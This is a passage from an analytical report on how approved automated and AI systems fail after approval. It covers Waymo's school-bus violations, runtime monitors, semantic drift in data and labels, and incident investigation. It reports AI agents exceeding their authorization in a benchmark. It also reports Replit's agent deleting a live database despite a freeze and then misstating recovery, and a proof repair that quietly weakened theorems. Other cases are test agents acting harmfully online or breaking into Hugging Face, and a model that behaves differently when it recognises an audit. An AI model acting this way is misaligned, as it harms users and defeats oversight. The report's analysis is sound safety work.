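The Atlanta event led the school district in Austin, Texas, to review video from cameras on its buses' stop arms. According to Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* (2025), the district's bus drivers had not reported any Waymo cars. In Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter to Waymo dated 20 November, the district's lawyers counted 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year. In one, a car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The lawyers asked Waymo to keep its cars off the streets while children travel to and from school, and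 Waymo refused.

Five of the 19 came after 5 November, when Waymo wrote to the district that software updates were in place. Those five may not show that the updates failed, because Waymo installed the new software in stages until 17 November and some of the cars may still have been running the old version. An event on 1 December is stronger evidence against the updates. The district's police chief, quoted in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* (2025), said a Waymo car passed a bus that had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute.

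Waymo filed a recall on 10 December covering 3,067 vehicles, though it had already updated all of them. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form on which a manufacturer explains a recall, Waymo traced the behaviour to a conflict between a rule to stay stopped for a school bus and a rule not to get in the way of priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses.

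Both rules had been in the software for some time without causing this failure. A release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most cars in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, when a car was waiting for a school bus, the software sometimes concluded that the car was blocking the bus and drove on to get out of its way. A later update gave priority to staying stopped. The software could have passed a test of either rule alone, because the fault appeared only when both applied at once.

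### The remote assistant's answer

A second cause emerged in January 2026. That month, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and makes recommendations but cannot regulate, opened its own inquiry. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the NTSB's preliminary findings on one event. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, a bus stopped on a four-lane Austin street to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

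Three other cars then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent a remote assistant, an employee who advises the cars from a distance, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed before the assistant, who was in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus, and so did the car behind it, making six vehicles in all. Nobody was hurt.

The software acted correctly until it asked the remote assistant a question. Under the definitions used here, the system still broke the rule, because the remote assistant is part of the routine that Waymo approved. The NTSB had not determined any cause when *School Bus Fleet*, a trade magazine, said in a headline that the agency had determined the cause to be human error. The NTSB has not explained what the assistant could see or how long the assistant had to answer. A blurred image or a badly worded question would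 suggest a problem with the design of the service. The same assistant might have answered correctly with a better view.

The violations continued into the spring. The NTSB added an event of 25 March to its inquiry (Talk1370, *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*, 2026). On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall worked. NHTSA wrote that most of the incidents it had identified came after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished installing the remedy. Waymo told Reuters that it had received no citations since March (*US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). The recall query is still open, and the NTSB has not published a probable cause.

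### Whether Waymo's approval was sound

The public record suggests that the cars were inside their approved conditions. On 12 January the weather was clear, the road was dry, it was daylight and the speed limit was 35 mph. Waymo blamed the earlier events on its software and did not claim that any car had left its operational design domain. NHTSA still asked Waymo to state for every incident whether the car had been within that domain (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, letter of 3 December 2025).

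As with the GPT-4o update, the class depends on whose approval an investigator considers. A city that assessed the cars in the spring could call the new behaviour drift, but the software had not changed since Waymo signed off the August release. By Waymo's own explanation, this is therefore a rule violation, provided that the sign-off was valid.

Nobody outside Waymo can yet tell whether the sign-off was sound, because the company has not published how many encounters with stopped school buses it tested before the August release or what failure rate it would accept. If it ran many such tests and the conflict between the two rules appeared in very few, the sign-off may have been sound, and some of the violations may have been residual failures. If it tested the new prediction method without any stopped school buses, it had no evidence that the cars would follow the school bus rule.

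In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, describes a difficulty for Waymo whether the behaviour was old or new. If it was old, he asks why Waymo had not found or fixed it before the public complaints. If it was new, he asks how it got through validation, and points out that millions of safe miles on earlier software did not predict it.

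Waymo's recall report supports the second possibility but doesn't account for every violation. Waymo attributed 12 citations, for events between 25 September and 14 November, to the conflict between the rules. The Austin district told CBS News that Waymo had received 20 by 1 December (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025). If both counted the same thing, at least eight of the Austin citations had some other cause. Atlanta's schools have recorded nine violations since May 2025, according to Education Week (2026). If any of those happened before the August release, Waymo's cars were already breaking the rule under older software.

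The November update had its own approval, and Waymo wrote that it installed the update after successful validation. That validation may have been sound for the narrow claim that the cars no longer drive off to avoid blocking a bus. The 12 January event does not contradict that claim, because the car drove off for a different reason. But Waymo had made a much broader claim when it assured the school district that the problem was solved.

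Another disagreement concerns how good the cars need to be. Waymo's safety board considered how often human drivers pass school buses illegally before it decided on the recall, and the company maintains that the update made its cars better than human drivers in this situation. Koopman's rough estimate is that they were perhaps ten times worse. Settling the comparison requires knowing how many stopped buses the cars met, and NHTSA has asked Waymo for that number.

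Waymo has mentioned only "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" nationwide (quoted in Carrier Management, 2026). If that means 3,000, the Austin district's average of 1.5 violations a week would be one per 2,000 encounters. The true rate would be higher, because the 1.5 violations are from Austin alone, while the encounters are national.

### Writing the rule so that a program can check it

A *runtime monitor* is a program that checks whether a system follows a rule, either while the system is running or afterwards from its logs. It needs the rule in an exact form. *Temporal logic* is a notation for rules about what must happen before, after or until something else. G X means X is true at every moment. X U Y means Y becomes true at some point, and X is true at every moment until then.

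Let *b* mean that a stopped school bus has its signals on, and *s* that the car is stationary. The symbol → means "if … then", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". The rule that a car must stay stopped until the signals are off is then:

G (*b* → (*s* U ¬*b*))

This version is too strict, because a car that is still braking when the lights come on would break it. Applying the rule only to a car that has already stopped removes the problem:

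G ((*b* ∧ *s*) → (*s* U ¬*b*))

But now a car that never stops cannot break the rule, because *b* ∧ *s* is never true. The monitor therefore needs a second formula, G (*b* → ¬*p*), where *p* means that the car is passing the bus. In School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, Austin's transport director complained that the cars treat a school bus like a stop sign and that some do not stop at all. A car that stops and then drives on breaks the formula for stopped cars, and a car that does not stop breaks the second.

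The table follows an invented car through one encounter, using the formula for stopped cars. The monitor takes a reading every second, and the table shows some of these readings.

| Second | Signals on | Car stationary | Verdict on this encounter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | No | Nothing to check |
| 2 | Yes | No | Nothing to check yet |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Not yet decided |
| 15 | Yes | Yes | Not yet decided |
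| 16 | Yes | No | Broken |

At second 15 the car has not broken the rule, but it could still drive off too early, so the monitor cannot give a final verdict. If the car had waited and the signals had turned off at second 40, the verdict would have changed to "kept" at that moment. If the recording had ended at second 15, the verdict would have stayed at "not yet decided", and an investigator should not count such a case as a pass. The formula as a whole also covers every future encounter, so no log can show that the car will always keep the rule, and the monitor can only report a violation or that it has found none so far.

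The timing of a verdict matters if the monitor can also control the brakes. The formula for stopped cars gives a verdict at second 16, when the car has barely moved and can still stop, while the formula about passing gives one only when the car is already alongside the bus.

The monitor also has to keep track of earlier events. Tuan and Sanyal define a compliant run as one in which every step passes every check. But a single snapshot of a car moving slowly near a bus with flashing lights doesn't show whether the car is braking or pulling away, so a check on that step works only if the record also shows whether the car had already stopped.

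### When the monitor misreads the bus

A monitor on the car usually relies on the car's own view of its surroundings. In the conflict that Waymo described, the car had recognised the bus and was yielding to it, so a monitor would have reported the violation as soon as the car moved. On 12 January, the remote assistant's answer led the car to treat the signals as inactive, and a monitor that accepted the answer would have recorded that the car followed the rule. In Atlanta, if Waymo's account is right, the monitor would have had nothing to check. The 12 January and Atlanta cases would both have been silent failures.

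Misreading the lights can also cause violations. The lights flash, so a single camera image can show them dark. Suppose a car reads ten images a second and wrongly concludes in 1% of them that the lights are off. Over a 20-second stop it reads 200 images, so the chance of at least one wrong "off" is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. A car that drove on after one such reading would break the law at most stops.

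Engineers can require the signals to be read as off for a full second before the car treats them as off. If the errors are independent, ten wrong readings in a row will practically never happen. But when a parked lorry hides the lights, every reading is wrong for the same reason, so waiting longer doesn't help.

A better remedy is to give the monitor a third reading, "unknown". The car treats "unknown" as "on" and stays where it is, and the log shows the encounter as undecided. However, the car may wait behind an empty parked bus until a person tells it to go. This makes the remote assistant the weak point again, so the car could ask a second person whenever the assistant's answer contradicts what its sensors detected.

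An investigator also needs a record that doesn't depend on the car. In Austin, cameras on the buses provided one, which is why the Austin count is so much better than anyone else's. In a letter dated 3 December, NHTSA asked Waymo how it monitors whether its cars obey signals mounted on buses.

### Agents that take more than the task needs

Perception is less of a problem for software agents, because their logs record each action exactly. A rule such as "verify the customer's identity before opening the account" is easy to check against a list of actions. A rule that an agent should use only the information it needs is much harder to check, because somebody first has to decide what each task needs.

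Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, listed the forbidden actions for each of 648 invented office tasks, so a program could count violations. A language model judged whether the agent had finished the job. Each task has an acceptable way to finish it and a tempting shortcut that breaks the rules. In one, a user asks an agent to draft a follow-up email. The contact record it already has is enough, but the agent can also look through private customer history and search a manager's mailbox. No attacker is involved, and nobody tells the agent to look.

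They tested 13 models in 25,207 runs. Four of the models show the pattern:

| Model | Finished the task | Broke a limit | Finished without breaking one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 57.1% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 92.5% | 60.5% | 37.0% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 82.5% | 23.6% | 62.7% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 26.9% | 2.9% | 25.1% |

The models that finished the most tasks also broke the most limits. Llama-4-Maverick broke few, mainly because it did little. Claude Sonnet 4.6 finished 92% of the tasks but only 40% within the rules, so a company that approved it on task completion alone would have missed the violations. Collecting too much data was the most common violation for almost every model and tended to happen early in a run. Agents usually went beyond the requested task later.

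Among the three models that broke limits most often, a task that led to a violation at least once did so in 83% to 86% of runs on average. Testing each task a few times would have exposed most of these violations. When Cao and colleagues had the agent write a plan before acting, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B broke limits in only 8% of runs, but the share of runs within the limits that finished the task fell from 94% to 23%.

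These figures don't estimate how often agents break rules at work, because Cao and colleagues kept a task only if two trial models took a forbidden shortcut in at least two of eight attempts. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B was one of the trial models, which may partly explain why it has the highest rate. Some violations may also have been hard to avoid. Eight models between them finished 86% of the tasks at least once without breaking a limit, but a person who checked 20 tasks judged the acceptable route workable in only 70% of them.

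This report does not count "authorization drift" as drift, because nothing changes after approval. Searching the manager's mailbox is a boundary breach if the operator never gave the agent access to it. The search is a rule violation if the agent had access for other purposes and a policy limited it to using only what the task required.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software companies, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, meaning that the agent was to change nothing without his permission. The agent nevertheless deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. It then wrongly told him that he could not restore the data.

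Nobody had certified this use, so the case does not strictly belong in any of the classes. It resembles a rule violation because the agent had access to the live database and only an instruction restrained it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones, so that an agent that ignored a freeze while working on the development copy could no longer delete the live data.

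## Changes in what data, labels and rules mean

An approved system can obey every rule as its approvers understood it and still fail because of a semantic change, in which a word, number or code it relies on stays the same but its *referent*, the thing it stands for, changes. At the invented hospital, "antibiotic time" originally meant the time a doctor ordered the drug, but came to mean the time a nurse gave it, about 70 minutes after the order.

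A semantic change often looks like concept drift in the statistics, because the same recorded values now go with a different risk, but it needs a different repair. Retraining the alert on new records would only adapt it to a late signal, whereas sending it the order time again would recover the 70 minutes. Investigators therefore need to find out whether the patients have changed or only the records of them. They can check data fields, labels, stored representations such as a search index, and rules or specifications.

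### Data fields

In 2008 Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston replaced the software that recorded its intensive care data, and the codes for every measurement changed. Heart rate, for example, went from item 211 to item 220045. Researchers usually receive these records with the dates scrambled, but Nestor, McDermott and colleagues obtained the real years for 21,877 patients for *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (2019). This let them train models on earlier patients and test them on later ones, as a hospital would have to.

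The models used data from a patient's first 24 hours in intensive care to predict whether the patient would die there or stay more than three days. They performed much worse after the change of software, even though the researchers retrained them every year on all the earlier data. For a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees, the AUROC fell by up to 0.29 for predicting death and up to 0.10 for predicting long stays. Experts then sorted the 181 measurements into 68 clinical concepts, so that items 211 and 220045, for example, both counted as heart rate. With these groups, the largest falls were 0.06 for death and 0.03 for long stays.

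Strictly, this is the reverse of a semantic change, because the identifier changed and the thing it referred to stayed the same. The case still measures how badly a model can fail when the link between the two breaks. This kind of change is also much easier to notice than a semantic change, since item 211 stops arriving and a count of missing values would reveal the problem on the first day.

If the new software had instead kept item 211 but used it for breathing rate, no values would be missing, but the average would drop from about 80 to about 16, and any check on the distribution of inputs would detect the change. If item 211 had become the average heart rate over the past hour instead of the latest reading, the overall average would stay the same and only the short spikes, which few hospitals monitor, would disappear.

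Grouping codes by concept can hide changes in how a value is measured. Nestor and colleagues put finger-prick, serum and whole-blood glucose measurements into one category. A model that receives only the category cannot distinguish the three, so somebody has to judge whether a switch from one to another matters.

The change to "antibiotic time" is hard to notice in the same way. The data still pass a format check, and a check on the inputs may or may not detect the change, depending on what the hospital counts. Suppose 100 emergency patients a day receive antibiotics, and each stays for six hours after the doctor's order. A daily total shows 100 patients with an antibiotic time both before and after the upgrade. Before the upgrade, a count at a random moment showed an average of 25 patients in the department with an antibiotic time (100 × 6/24). Now the field stays empty for the first 70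 minutes after each order, so the average is about 20. Staff who notice the drop may think there are fewer infections.

Comparing two fields is more informative. If doctors usually order antibiotics ten minutes after ordering a blood culture, the gap between the two recorded times jumps to about 80 minutes for nearly every patient on the day of the upgrade. An investigator can also compare the antibiotic time field with the pharmacy's record of orders. Twenty patients would be enough, because the change affects all of them. Both checks require someone to have written down which event the field stands for.

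Hospitals and researchers don't always agree on what a recorded time refers to. The definition of suspected infection in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* uses the time the culture was ordered but the time the first antibiotic dose was given. Cohen, Foster and colleagues (2024) note in *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance* that in the Boston records, prescriptions written before a patient reached intensive care have a date but no time, so an analyst who reads that field as a time of day would be wrong.

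### Labels

A label is the answer that developers train or test a model against, such as "this patient had sepsis". If a medical body revises the definition of sepsis, some patients gain or lose the label even though their health has not changed.

A hospital can measure the effect in advance by evaluating the same predictions against several definitions. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, did this with the second version of Epic's sepsis model at the Mass General Brigham hospitals. They trained the model locally using the Sepsis-3 definition, then recorded its scores for 198,494 hospital visits in 2024 without showing them to clinicians.

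| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Share of flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| SEP-1 | Quality reporting by US hospitals | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% |

The model and the patients are the same in every row. The last column uses a score threshold that balances sensitivity and specificity. If a hospital approved the model on Sepsis-3 and later switched to the Adult Sepsis Event, the share of alerts that are true would immediately halve. Sepsis is rarer under the second definition, but by the prevalence formula that alone would lower the share only to about 8%. The rest of the fall occurs because the definitions identify different patients. The AUROC is higher under SEP-1, so a sudden improvement can also be a sign that a label has changed. The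 Adult Sepsis Event may itself change, since an updated version is under consideration.

A label can change even when the published definition does not. Sepsis-3 does not state when sepsis begins, so researchers variously use the time when organs start to fail, the time when doctors suspect an infection, or the earlier of the two. Cohen and colleagues trained three kinds of model on each of these onset times. The choice of onset time changed the AUROC by up to 6 percentage points, while the choice of model changed it by 1 to 5. The best model for the onset time that was hardest to predict had a lower AUROC (0.829) than the weakest model for the easiest (0.844). Much of the difference between onset times arose because each excluded different patients, and it narrowed when the researchers excluded the same patients throughout. A programmer who rewrites the onset calculation during routine maintenance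 could therefore change the label and the model's measured accuracy.

A change in coding standards can affect many diseases at once. In October 2015 American hospitals moved from the ninth to the tenth version of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), and the number of diagnosis codes rose from about 13,000 to 68,000. Lee, Yin and Zhang (2023), in *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records*, trained a model on insurance claims up to the end of 2013 to predict heart failure and stroke. The model's AUROC declined gradually, then fell rapidly between October and December 2015, even though they had translated every old code into a new one with the official conversion table. The table is not one-to-one. They cite a finding that 27% of diagnosis codes had convoluted mappings and 3% had none.

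Some codes also became about twice as frequent after the switch. Diseases rarely become twice as common overnight, so a jump on the date of a coding change probably comes from the coding. Checks on the inputs can detect such a jump. In *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts*, Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025) compared the yearly distribution of inputs in 239,246 admissions to the Boston hospital. They found a clear break around the change of codes, even though they had grouped the codes into broad chapters common to both versions. Models that predicted death in hospital worked best on years that used the same version of the codes as their training data. The death rate was stable, which rules out label shift. However, the records give only an approximate year of admission, and other things may have changed at about the same time.

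In that study the codes were only inputs, and the outcome was death, whose definition does not change when codes are revised. For heart failure and stroke, codes defined the outcome as well. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* suggests that labels taken from billing codes are more likely to be affected by such changes than labels computed from laboratory values. Its models for sepsis and delirium, which used billing-code labels, showed a shift in calibration. The paper names the labels as the suspected cause but does not test that explanation.

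### Stored representations

Many AI systems search a collection of documents before they answer. An embedding model turns each document into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and an index stores the vectors. The system turns a user's question into a vector too and retrieves the documents whose vectors are most similar to it. The usual measure, cosine similarity, is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

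The numbers in an embedding have meaning only relative to the model that produced them. Suppose one model represents a sepsis guideline as (1, 0) and the hospital's parking rules as (0, 1), while a newer model swaps the two. If the hospital rebuilds its index with the newer model but still encodes questions with the old one, a question about sepsis becomes (1, 0), and the search returns the parking rules with a perfect similarity of 1.

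*Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026), a study of 150 incidents, describes a mismatch of this kind at one company. A scheduled job rebuilt the index with the embedding model text-embedding-3-small, but the part that handled questions still used its predecessor, text-embedding-ada-002. Both models produce lists of 1,536 numbers by default, so a check on list length would have passed. The average similarity of retrieved documents dropped from 0.78 to 0.41. The system still returned the usual number of documents, and the language model wrote fluent answers from irrelevant ones for nine days, until a user complained.

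In a second case, a rebuild changed how the system normalised its embeddings, which usually means scaling each one to a length of 1. About 40% of the top search results became irrelevant, and the F1 score of the answers fell from 0.82 to 0.59. Nobody noticed for eleven days. This can happen when the software calculates similarity without dividing by length, which is only correct if every length is 1. A relevant document with a true similarity of 0.8 and a length of 1 then ranks below an irrelevant one with a similarity of 0.3 and a length of 3, which scores 0.9.

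In both cases, every component passed its health checks because those checks measured speed, errors and uptime. Paul and Nandy propose a check between the components that raises an alarm when the average similarity of the retrieved documents falls below a threshold, which they set at 0.62 on their test system. At that setting, it would have caught the first mismatch immediately but might have missed the second, in which most of the retrieved documents were still relevant. The threshold must also be reset whenever a company properly changes embedding models, because typical similarity scores differ between models. A safer check is to keep a list of questions for which staff know the right document, and to run them after each rebuild.

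### Rules and specifications

In the formulas for school buses, *b* stands for a stopped bus with its signals on. Suppose a state requires drivers to stop only for red lights, and then amends its law to include amber ones. The car, the formula and the monitor stay as the company approved them. The log shows the car following the rule at every bus, but the car now breaks the law each time it passes a bus with amber lights. This looks like a rule violation, but someone has to update the formula, because testing the car more thoroughly against the old one would not prevent the next violation. An investigator also has to judge each action by the law in force that day, since passing a bus with amber lights was legal before the amendment.

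The meaning of words in the certificate can also change. The invented hospital approved its alert for adult patients. Suppose everyone in its test was at least 18. If the hospital later decides to treat 16-year-olds as adults, the words "adult patients in the emergency department" appear to cover them, although nobody tested the alert on patients that young. Investigators should read "adult" as the hospital meant it on the day of approval.

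Sometimes a rule changes but an old copy stays in the system. *You Can't CAPA What You Can't Classify*, a Med Device Online column on quality management (CAPA stands for corrective and preventive action), gives a hypothetical example in which a language model drafts a report that cites a superseded operating procedure. The company's team first blames the model for making things up and spends several days on the wrong part of the system. The actual cause is that nobody had removed the old file from the document index, and rewriting the model's instructions would not have removed it.

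Formal specifications are more exact than laws, but people can still change what a theorem states while keeping its name. *Contract-Aware Rescue of a Drifted Isabelle Development* (Woodcock, Leite and colleagues, 2026) documents this in the researchers' own project, which concerned a controller for a pump that feeds two connected water tanks. They wrote the definitions and main theorems in Isabelle, a proof checker like Lean, left ten proofs unfinished and used ChatGPT to help complete them. They went through 59 distinct versions, 36 of them broken, and reached one that Isabelle accepted without any gaps.

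They then compared the result with their original outline. Of 100 original definitions, theorems and other named items, 16 had changed. Some changes were harmless or useful, such as a definition that the outline had left blank. Two were serious:

- The outline required each water level to stay strictly below the tank's capacity. "Less than" had become "at most", so a completely full tank counted as safe, and the overflow monitor reported that all was well.
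- The main theorem was meant to show that the controller meets four goals: no overflow, settling soon after the target level changes, staying at the target, and doing so for enough of the time. In the new version, the last three goals were among the theorem's premises.

If *S*, *B*, *K* and *V* stand for the four goals and *A* for the legitimate assumptions, the theorem should have been

*A* → (*S* ∧ *B* ∧ *K* ∧ *V*)

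and had become

(*A* ∧ *B* ∧ *K* ∧ *V*) → (*S* ∧ *B* ∧ *K* ∧ *V*).

The second statement is true, but only *S* needed a proof, because *B*, *K* and *V* each follow from themselves. The exported theorem was still named as if it established end-to-end assurance.

The changes happened unnoticed while the team was repairing proofs, before anyone could have relied on the controller, so no incident followed. The same could happen after approval, whenever engineers repair a proof to fit an update. Rerunning Isabelle would not reveal such a change, because Isabelle checks whatever theorem is in the file.

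For their second attempt, Woodcock and colleagues used a tool that accepts a new version only if Isabelle accepts it and nothing has changed outside the parts that people had opened for editing. In a test, someone weakened a theorem until it was trivial. Isabelle accepted the weakened file, but the tool rejected it. By 31 July 2026 the team had completed all ten proofs within the original structure. They still have to prove that the controller's step-by-step operation always fits the description the main theorem starts from. The tool can't check whether a permitted change to a definition preserves its meaning, so a person has to review those changes.

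### Proofs that an answer stays the same

Neural-network verifiers usually guarantee that the network's answer stays the same within a distance ε of a given input. This is desirable only if the true label is also constant in that region, which is an assumption about what the inputs mean that the proof does not establish.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, showed that changes within a certified limit can alter an image's correct label. They examined a classifier of handwritten digits with a proof that, for 87% of the test images, its answer was correct and would not change if every pixel changed by up to 0.4, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The researchers altered images within that limit to resemble different digits, and asked 40 people to label them.

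On 100 images altered by a program, the classifier gave the original label 96% of the time but matched people's labels 63% of the time. On 50 images altered by hand, it matched their labels 12% of the time. The proof was correct, and the classifier still output "3", as guaranteed, when people saw a 5.

Training for more robustness made this worse. On the program's images that people had relabelled, an ordinary network gave the new label 51% of the time, and one of the most robust networks did so 8% of the time. Choosing a smaller ε helps, but there is no simple recipe for the right distance. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance measure that is always consistent with the true labels is as hard as classifying every input correctly. Their experiments used only simple images of digits, and someone had to alter the images deliberately.

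The certified region in this experiment was too large from the beginning, but a revised definition can cause the same mismatch later. Suppose a program labels patients as feverish or not, and the hospital defines fever as 38.0°C or more. A proof shows that the program's answer for a patient at 37.4°C stays "not feverish" if the reading changes by up to 0.5°C. That answer is right across the whole region, from 36.9°C to 37.9°C. If the hospital lowers its limit to 37.8°C, the proof still holds, but the answer is now wrong from 37.8°C to 37.9°C. Rerunning the proof would not detect this, so the hospital has to compare the region with the new definition.

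### Re-auditing shared terms

When AI agents send each other instructions in ordinary words, they may use the same word differently, and updates to either agent can widen the difference. *Post-Deterministic Distributed Systems* (He and Yu, 2026) gives the example of two agents whose criteria for a healthy database slowly diverge until one cuts connections while the other adds capacity, even though each is working normally by its own criteria.

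Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication*, propose to certify words one at a time, by testing whether two agents apply them to the same cases. Suppose the invented hospital has one agent that marks patients as "high-risk" and another that assigns beds accordingly. The procedure would be:

1. Show both agents the same recorded cases and ask each whether "high-risk" applies. They can answer yes, no or neutral. Store every answer in a log that outsiders can check.
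2. Count the cases in which both gave a definite answer (*k*), and how many of those answers contradicted each other (*c*).
3. Calculate the coverage, which is *k* divided by the number of cases in which at least one agent gave a definite answer. Low coverage means that the agents rarely use the word on the same cases.
4. Calculate an upper bound *u* on the true rate of contradiction.
5. Certify the word if *u* is at most a chosen limit and the coverage is high enough.

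The agents then use only certified words for decisions that need agreement. The hospital regularly repeats the test on a new sample of recent cases and withdraws any word that fails.

The bound in step 4 is the Wilson bound. With *p* = *c*/*k*,

*u* = [*p* + *z*²/2*k* + *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*k* + *z*²/4*k*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*k*).

The value of *z* sets the confidence level, and 1.96 gives 97.5%. Suppose the hospital chooses a limit of 0.08 and at approval finds 4 contradictions in 200 cases. Then *p* is 0.02, the top of the fraction is 0.0200 + 0.0096 + 0.0217 = 0.0513, the bottom is 1.0192, and *u* is about 0.050, so the word passes. Six months later there are 12 contradictions in 200 new cases. Now *p* is 0.06, the top is 0.0600 + 0.0096 + 0.0343 = 0.1039, and *u* is about 0.102, so the hospital withdraws the word. Schoenegger and colleagues use 95% confidence (*z* = 1.645) in their experiments,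 which would make *u* about 0.044 and 0.094 and lead to the same decisions.

A failed re-audit doesn't by itself show that a word's meaning has changed. At 97.5% confidence, nine contradictions in 200 are enough to fail, so a word with a true contradiction rate of 5%, well under the limit, would fail about two times in three. To decide whether the agents have drifted apart, an investigator should compare the two audits directly. If the true rate had stayed the same, a rise from 4 contradictions to 12, or a more uneven one, would occur by chance about 4% of the time.

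In simulations with six colour words, restricting two agents to certified words cut their disagreement by 72%, from 7.4% to 2.1%, when their meanings differed moderately. When their meanings were random, disagreement fell by 96%, but in 95 of 100 runs no word was certified. Even two agents with identical meanings and a little random noise kept only 3.8 of the six words on average.

Another simulation changed one agent's word meanings after certification. Without a re-audit, disagreement on the certified words rose from 2.2% to 4.6%. Re-auditing removed the affected word and brought disagreement back to about 2%, but the average number of certified words fell from 4.4 to 3.5. The researchers then had the agent with fewer definite answers adopt the other's meaning and retake the test, which raised the average to 4.0. They describe this last step as a sketch, and its weakness is that the agent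 that answers more often may be the one that is wrong.

They also tested two versions of a small language model that had been trained to moderate online content differently. The words "benign" and "sensitive" passed, but "harmful", "misleading", "spam" and "escalate" failed. With only the two words that passed, disagreement fell from 5.3% to 2.6%, which may amount to only a couple of contradictions across 50 test cases. Moderators would also find it hard to work without the four words that failed.

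The method tests single words, so agents that agree on "high" and on "risk" could still disagree on "high-risk". It also assumes that agents answer an audit as they would act in real use. Schoenegger and colleagues think current systems probably can't plan the deception needed to defeat the method, but a model that recognises a test may behave differently without planning to deceive.

The audit also compares the agents only with each other. If one supplier updates both of the hospital's agents and they start using the same narrower meaning of "high-risk", they will not contradict each other. The term will stay certified while patients who used to count as high-risk lose their beds. To detect this, the hospital could keep the cases that its clinicians labelled at approval and test each agent on them separately.

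## Reconstructing a single incident

Suppose the invented hospital now investigates why the 58-year-old man's alert closed after 12 minutes without a clinician's review. The four possible explanations are a timer, a limit on the number of open alerts, a rule about bed changes, and a clerk's mistake. The investigator has to choose among them while the alert is still running on other patients, using records that the hospital may overwrite within weeks.

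### Containing the harm and keeping the evidence

The first priority is to protect other patients. A nurse can check all the alerts that closed tonight without a reviewer's name while technicians turn off automatic closing. Switching the alert off entirely would also stop unreviewed alerts from closing, but it would leave every other septic patient without a warning. Before they change a setting, the technicians should copy the settings, the logs and the list of open alerts, because a restart may clear them. If a patient is in danger and copying would take too long, they should act first and write down what they changed and when.

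In July 2026, the security team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Staff found that some of the agents under test had taken potentially harmful actions directed at real people and organisations on the internet. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, which cut the machines' connections but kept their contents. They then reviewed all 122 runs of the exercise, with automated scans and by hand, and found actions beyond the scope of the test in ten of them.

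Containment can also make evidence unavailable. In the same month, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI afterwards deactivated and encrypted the main model involved. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that its researchers could not query that model. OpenAI told them that its own staff couldn't either. METR had proposed that outside investigators should be able to run the models involved, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Deactivating and encrypting the model was probably the safe choice, but it meant that nobody could replay the incident with it.

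### Which records test which cause

Ezell and colleagues start from the possible causes of an incident with an AI agent and work out which records could confirm or rule out each one.

| Kind of cause | What it covers | Records that test it |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, learning methods, the system prompt, and the scaffolding (the code that connects the model to its users and tools) | System prompts, scaffolding logs, design documents, change logs |
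| Contextual factors | How the user defined the task, the tools available, the information the agent received | User prompts, outside content, tool versions, permissions, errors and stored data |
| Cognitive errors | Flaws in observing, understanding, deciding or carrying out actions | The model's written reasoning, its answers and its actions |

Ezell and colleagues divide the causes of an incident into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. System and contextual factors lead to the cognitive error, which is the cause closest to the harm. They use "cognitive error" to describe visible flaws in what an agent does, and do not assume that agents think as people do. The agent's written reasoning and the record of its actions help to test for all three kinds of cause.

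One incident can have a cause of each kind, as when the hospital's laboratory agent stopped paging doctors about high potassium. Suppose the doctor's reply did not name her patient, which is a contextual factor. The scaffolding saved the agent's note without a patient number, which is a system factor. The agent then applied an instruction about one patient to all patients, which is an error of understanding. The hospital can quickly fix the scaffolding and ask doctors to name patients, but only the model's developer can retrain the model.

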